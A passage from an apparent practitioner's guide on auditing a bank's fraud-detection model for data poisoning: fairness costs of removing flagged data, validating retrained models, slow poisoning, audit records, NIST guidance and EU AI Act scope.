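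Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this effect on images. Their models classified celebrities' hair as blond or not, and blond men were the smallest group in the data. EPIc, an existing defence, deleted training examples whose effect on the model was unlike that of the others. It deleted blond men at a similar rate to poisoned examples.

When the researchers prevented EPIc from deleting training examples of blond men, the model's accuracy on its worst group was about 55%. When EPIc ran normally, that accuracy fell to 41%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%. A bank that checked only overall accuracy would miss a drop like this.

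Giving extra weight to examples that are difficult for the model is a common way to help small groups, but it can also help an attacker. In the same study, one such method raised a backdoor attack's success rate from 0.3% to 97.7% because it gave extra weight to the poisoned examples too.

The group removal test assesses an account by its effect on trusted examples, so it may treat unusual customers more fairly than EPIc does if the trusted set includes people like them. If the set contains no payments from night workers, the test does not count how their accounts help the model recognise such payments. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect a similar problem in other defences that rely on a small clean set, unless someone has balanced the set carefully.

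Removing training examples can harm minorities, but the harm is not always large. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, studied a filter that removes examples to protect privacy and found that the effect on minorities was mild when their groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples. Keeping all the data does not guarantee equal treatment either. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels protected the majority better than a minority that made up 30% of the data.

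### Measuring the harm before deletion

The bank can calculate what share of each customer segment the audit would remove. The 1,050 flags from the first test might divide like this:

| Segment | Accounts | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried employees | 80,000 | 480 | 0.6% |
| Students | 12,000 | 120 | 1.0% |
| Small businesses | 5,000 | 250 | 5.0% |
| Customers who regularly send money abroad | 3,000 | 200 | 6.7% |

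A high share doesn't prove that the flags are wrong, since an attacker may have registered many accounts as small businesses. Investigators should check a random sample of flagged accounts from each segment to find out how many are honest.

The bank should then train a model without the flagged accounts and compare its recall and false positive rate in each segment with those of the current model. It should also train a second model after removing the same number of accounts from each segment at random. If both new models perform worse than the current model on small businesses, the cause is probably having less data. If only the first does, the flagged accounts contained information that the model needs.

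*Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) includes a similar check in its search for poison. Its method looks for abnormal examples separately within each subgroup and class, removes one suspicious set at a time and tests the retrained model on clean data. This avoids comparing, say, a plumbing firm with students, but it requires the bank to have clean examples from every subgroup.

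### Removing data without restricting the customer

Freezing an account requires much stronger evidence than leaving its payments out of the training data. Leaving out an honest customer's payments may slightly worsen the model's decisions about that customer, but freezing their account can stop them from paying rent. If the bank froze all 1,050 accounts in the example, about 1,000 honest customers would lose access to their money.

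The group removal test measures an account's effect on a model but can't establish what the account's owner intended. Even in a confirmed case, the owner may be a victim who needs new login details and a refund rather than a closed account. The bank should restrict an account only for reasons that would justify it without the test, such as a confirmed fraudulent payment or a false identity.

The audit's flags should not become fraud labels or features in the live model. If they did, an honest customer flagged by mistake would get higher fraud scores, and the next audit might use those scores as further evidence.

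During an investigation, the bank can let the customer keep paying as usual but leave the account's new payments out of training. This also avoids telling an attacker which accounts the bank has found.

### Checking the retrained model

The bank chose which accounts to remove because the model did better on the trusted set without them. Some of that improvement is due to chance, so the bank needs to test the retrained model on trusted examples that it did not use in the audit. Good detection scores cannot replace this test, as the experiments on label checks showed.

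**Recall by fraud type and customer segment.** The bank should set both models to the same false positive rate and compare how much of each type of fraud they catch in each customer segment. Eight fraud types and five segments give 40 comparisons, and about two will look significantly worse by chance at the usual 5% level. The bank should repeat any that look worse with new examples before rejecting the model.

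**Money lost.** Recall counts a €20 fraud and a €5,000 fraud equally. If the new model catches ten more €20 frauds but misses one more €5,000 fraud, its recall rises but losses increase by €4,800.

The bank should test the retrained model on the frauds that prompted the audit, and on variants with different amounts, shops and times. It should keep all of these out of the training data, because the model might otherwise learn to recognise those particular cases and still have the weakness. If the attack still works, some of the poisoned data probably remains.

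Comparing the new model only with the previous day's can miss slow poisoning. Zeng and colleagues, in their survey of financial AI, describe an experiment on artificial data in which an attacker added a few harmful examples at each retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The bank should therefore also compare the new model with one trained on data from before the suspected attack. The older model's training data lacks recent fraud, so the comparison is most useful for the kind of payment under attack. If the attack's starting date is uncertain, the bank can use models from several dates.

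The retrained model can score real payments for several weeks while the old one continues to make the decisions. Investigators then check a sample of the payments on which the two disagree. This trial can't show what would have happened to payments that the old model refused, so the bank might next let the new model decide on 5% of payments. It should keep the old model ready in case the new one has problems. If the attack is still going on, the bank can add a temporary rule that blocks the affected kind of payment, so that customers aren't left exposed for weeks.

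### Records for a later audit

Another auditor should be able to start from the bank's records, run the same tests and arrive at the same list of accounts. The bank needs to keep:

- a copy of the training data as it was before any changes, with its hash and the history of each label;
- the grouping feature, the software version, the model settings and the random numbers used in training;
- both trusted sets, with the name of the person who verified each example;
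- the thresholds and the value of *q*, with proof that staff chose them before seeing the results;
- the results for every account tested, including those the bank did not flag;
- the investigators' evidence, the action taken on each account, and who approved it;
- the old and new models, with the results of all the checks.

The bank should keep the results for unflagged accounts because a later auditor may want to apply a different threshold or look for accounts that were nearly flagged. It must also keep deleted payments in a separate archive that the training system can't read. Without these payments, nobody could repeat the test or restore a wrongly flagged customer's data. Data protection law may limit how long the bank can keep this archive, so it should set a deletion date at the start.

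Some training software gives slightly different results each time, even with the same data and settings. The bank should run the original test several times and record how much the results vary, so that a later auditor can tell this normal variation from a real difference.

### Official guidance and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, which it describes as voluntary guidance, calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. NIST also cites a proof that defences against poisoning of a whole subpopulation have fundamental limits. It suggests tracking where data came from, controlling access, cleaning the data and checking that nobody has altered it. It also mentions differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a model, but warns that this may lower accuracy.

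Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the rules start to apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Most technical standards for helping companies comply were still in development.

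A model that only detects payment fraud will probably not be subject to these rules. Point 5(b) of Annex III, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. Such a system stays outside point 5(b) even if its output may later be used in a credit assessment.

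Under the draft, anti-money-laundering systems don't benefit from the fraud exception, but they are outside point 5(b) anyway unless they are also used to assess creditworthiness. Life and health insurance has no fraud exception, so a system that sets prices remains high-risk even if it also detects fraud. Systems that only check insurance claims may fall outside the category. The Commission published the draft for consultation, and the final version may differ.
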